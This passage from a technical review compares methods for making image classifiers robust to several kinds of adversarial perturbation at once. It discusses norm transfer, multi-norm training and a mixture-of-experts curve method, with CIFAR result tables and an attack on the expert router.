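| Next closest in l∞ accuracy | 29.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Third closest | 33.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

All three networks lost nearly all their robustness in the other norms. The single-step network's l1 and l2 accuracies lie between those of the other two, and with 1,000 test images, a difference of one point is only ten images. The poor transfer therefore seems to come more from l∞ training than from the single step. One single-step network isn't enough to confirm this, particularly as the three networks may differ in size and training schedule.

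The ImageNet budgets also make this test harder than the usual one on CIFAR. An l∞ guarantee of 4/255 covers only about 1/190 of the l2 budget on ImageNet, compared with 1/16 at the usual CIFAR budgets. A single-step CIFAR-10 network that keeps its l∞ robustness might therefore do well under l2 at 0.5, as the study's l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks did. The results for those networks give less reason to expect much robustness under l1.

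If single-step training collapses, robustness also fails in the other norms at large enough budgets. In the comparison by Teymourian and colleagues, a collapsed CIFAR-10 network had 0.2% accuracy under PGD with an l∞ budget of 3/255. These changes have an l2 size of at most about 0.65, so an l2 attacker with that budget could also use them, and the network's true l2 accuracy there is at most 0.2%. Their l1 size is at most about 36, so the same limit applies to l1 budgets of 36 or more, but it doesn't settle what happens at the usual l1 budget of 12.

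### Training on several families at once

If robustness doesn't carry over, a network can train on every family that matters. Given one adversarial example from each of k attacks, with changes δ₁ to δₖ, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to combine them:

average loss = [ L(x + δ₁) + … + L(x + δₖ) ] / k

largest loss = max( L(x + δ₁), …, L(x + δₖ) )

Either way, the program has to run every attack, so training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks. A cheaper option is to pick one attack at random for each batch. Laidlaw and colleagues compared all three on CIFAR-10, with the same four attacks and budgets as before:

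| Training on all four attacks | Clean, % | l∞, % | l2, % | Spatial, % | Recolouring, % | All four, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attack | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 |
| Average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
| Largest loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |

Training on the largest loss, which uses only the most damaging attack for each image, gave the best union accuracy but did much worse against individual attacks than networks trained on one attack each. It lost 23 points under l∞, 17 under l2 and 14 under the spatial attack. Its clean accuracy was only 2.8 points below that of the l∞-trained network. Compared with training on the average loss, it doubled spatial accuracy but lost 14 points under l∞.

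Training on randomly chosen attacks gave a union accuracy of only 0.7%. Even under l∞ attacks alone, the network was less than half as accurate as one trained only on l∞ attacks. Perceptual training reached a slightly higher union accuracy than training on the attack with the largest loss, in a quarter of the training time.

The loss in clean accuracy looks different when all the attacks are lp attacks. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an existing multi-norm method, to which they added a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. They used AutoAttack to compare this with earlier methods at two sets of budgets, both with an l1 budget of 12.

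| Method | l∞ and l2 budgets | Clean, % | l∞, % | l2, % | l1, % | All three, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 2/255 and 0.5 | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 2/255 and 0.5 | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | 2/255 and 0.5 | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Croce and Hein | 8/255 and 1.5 | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 8/255 and 1.5 | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
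| Jin and colleagues | 8/255 and 1.5 | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

In every row, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the lowest of the three accuracies, so nearly every image classified correctly under the hardest attack is also classified correctly under the other two. The hardest attack is l1 at the smaller budgets and l2 at the larger ones, so the choice of budgets determines which norm limits union accuracy.

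Croce and Hein's method trains on l1 and l∞ attacks and relies on this to produce l2 robustness as well. An l2 test at radius 1.5 goes far beyond the radius of about 0.61 given by their formula for linear classifiers. This may be why their method reached only 25.5% accuracy under l2 attacks while keeping the highest clean accuracy at those budgets.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues lets us estimate how much multi-norm training reduces accuracy. With the same type of network and the same penalty strength, training on l∞ attacks alone gave 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while training on all three norms at the larger budgets gave 74.9% and 43.4%. Multi-norm training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and l∞ robustness by about three, although other parts of the training may also have differed. The penalty itself raised union accuracy by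 only 0.8 points at the smaller budgets and 0.4 at the larger ones, which could be variation between runs.

### Separate experts for each norm

On CIFAR-100, union accuracy is much lower. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid the compromise of using one set of weights for all three norms. They begin with one network trained against l1 attacks and another trained against l∞, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and join them by a curve:

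θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂

The curve runs from the l1-trained network at t = 0 to the l∞-trained network at t = 1. Training adjusts only ω, which bends the curve, so that the networks along it resist l1, l2 and l∞ attacks. Networks near each end remain the most robust to attacks in that end's norm, while l2 robustness is highest in between.

Zhang and Wang pick four networks from the curve, one each for clean, l1, l2 and l∞ accuracy. They store four versions, called experts, of each of the three layers that matter most for robustness, and a single shared copy of every other layer. In each of the three layers, a small component called a router selects one expert for each image.

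The tests ran AutoAttack on a trained WideResNet-28-10, with budgets of 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. MSD (multi steepest descent) trains one set of weights on the strongest of the three attacks for each image, and ERMC uses a single network from a curve like the one above.

| CIFAR-100 | Clean, % | l1, % | l2, % | l∞, % | All three, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.72 | 24.85 | 33.16 | 17.63 | 15.21 |
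| ERMC | 55.65 | 17.42 | 35.90 | 18.32 | 15.86 |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 28.40 | 36.48 | 19.71 | 18.23 |

The paper gives no results for networks trained on one norm, so the trade-off in multi-norm training is harder to judge here. As a rough comparison, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark had similar clean accuracy (57.6%) and 26.9% accuracy under l∞. Robust CurveMoE's l∞ accuracy is about seven points lower, despite its larger network. Even N-FGSM reached 24.9% under l∞ in that benchmark, although Pan and Yao did not test it under l1 or l2.

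The router also gives an attacker a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an l∞ attack that steers images to the l1 expert, which is weaker against l∞ changes, and makes that expert misclassify them. Accuracy fell to 14.58%. If this figure is for the whole network at the usual budget, the network's true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, which is lower than the reported 18.23% and lower than both baselines. The baselines have no router, so they did not face a comparable test. On 100 ImageNet classes, the same attack left accuracy at 38.18%, compared with a reported union accuracy of 39.65%, so the network lost less of its advantage there.

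To limit this weakness, the method accepts only experts from networks whose worst-norm accuracy is within two points of the best on the curve. Widening the margin to ten points improved every standard result on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracy rising to 62.7% and l∞ accuracy to 22.3%, but accuracy under the attack on the router fell to 9.7%. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have missed this drop and favored the wider margin.
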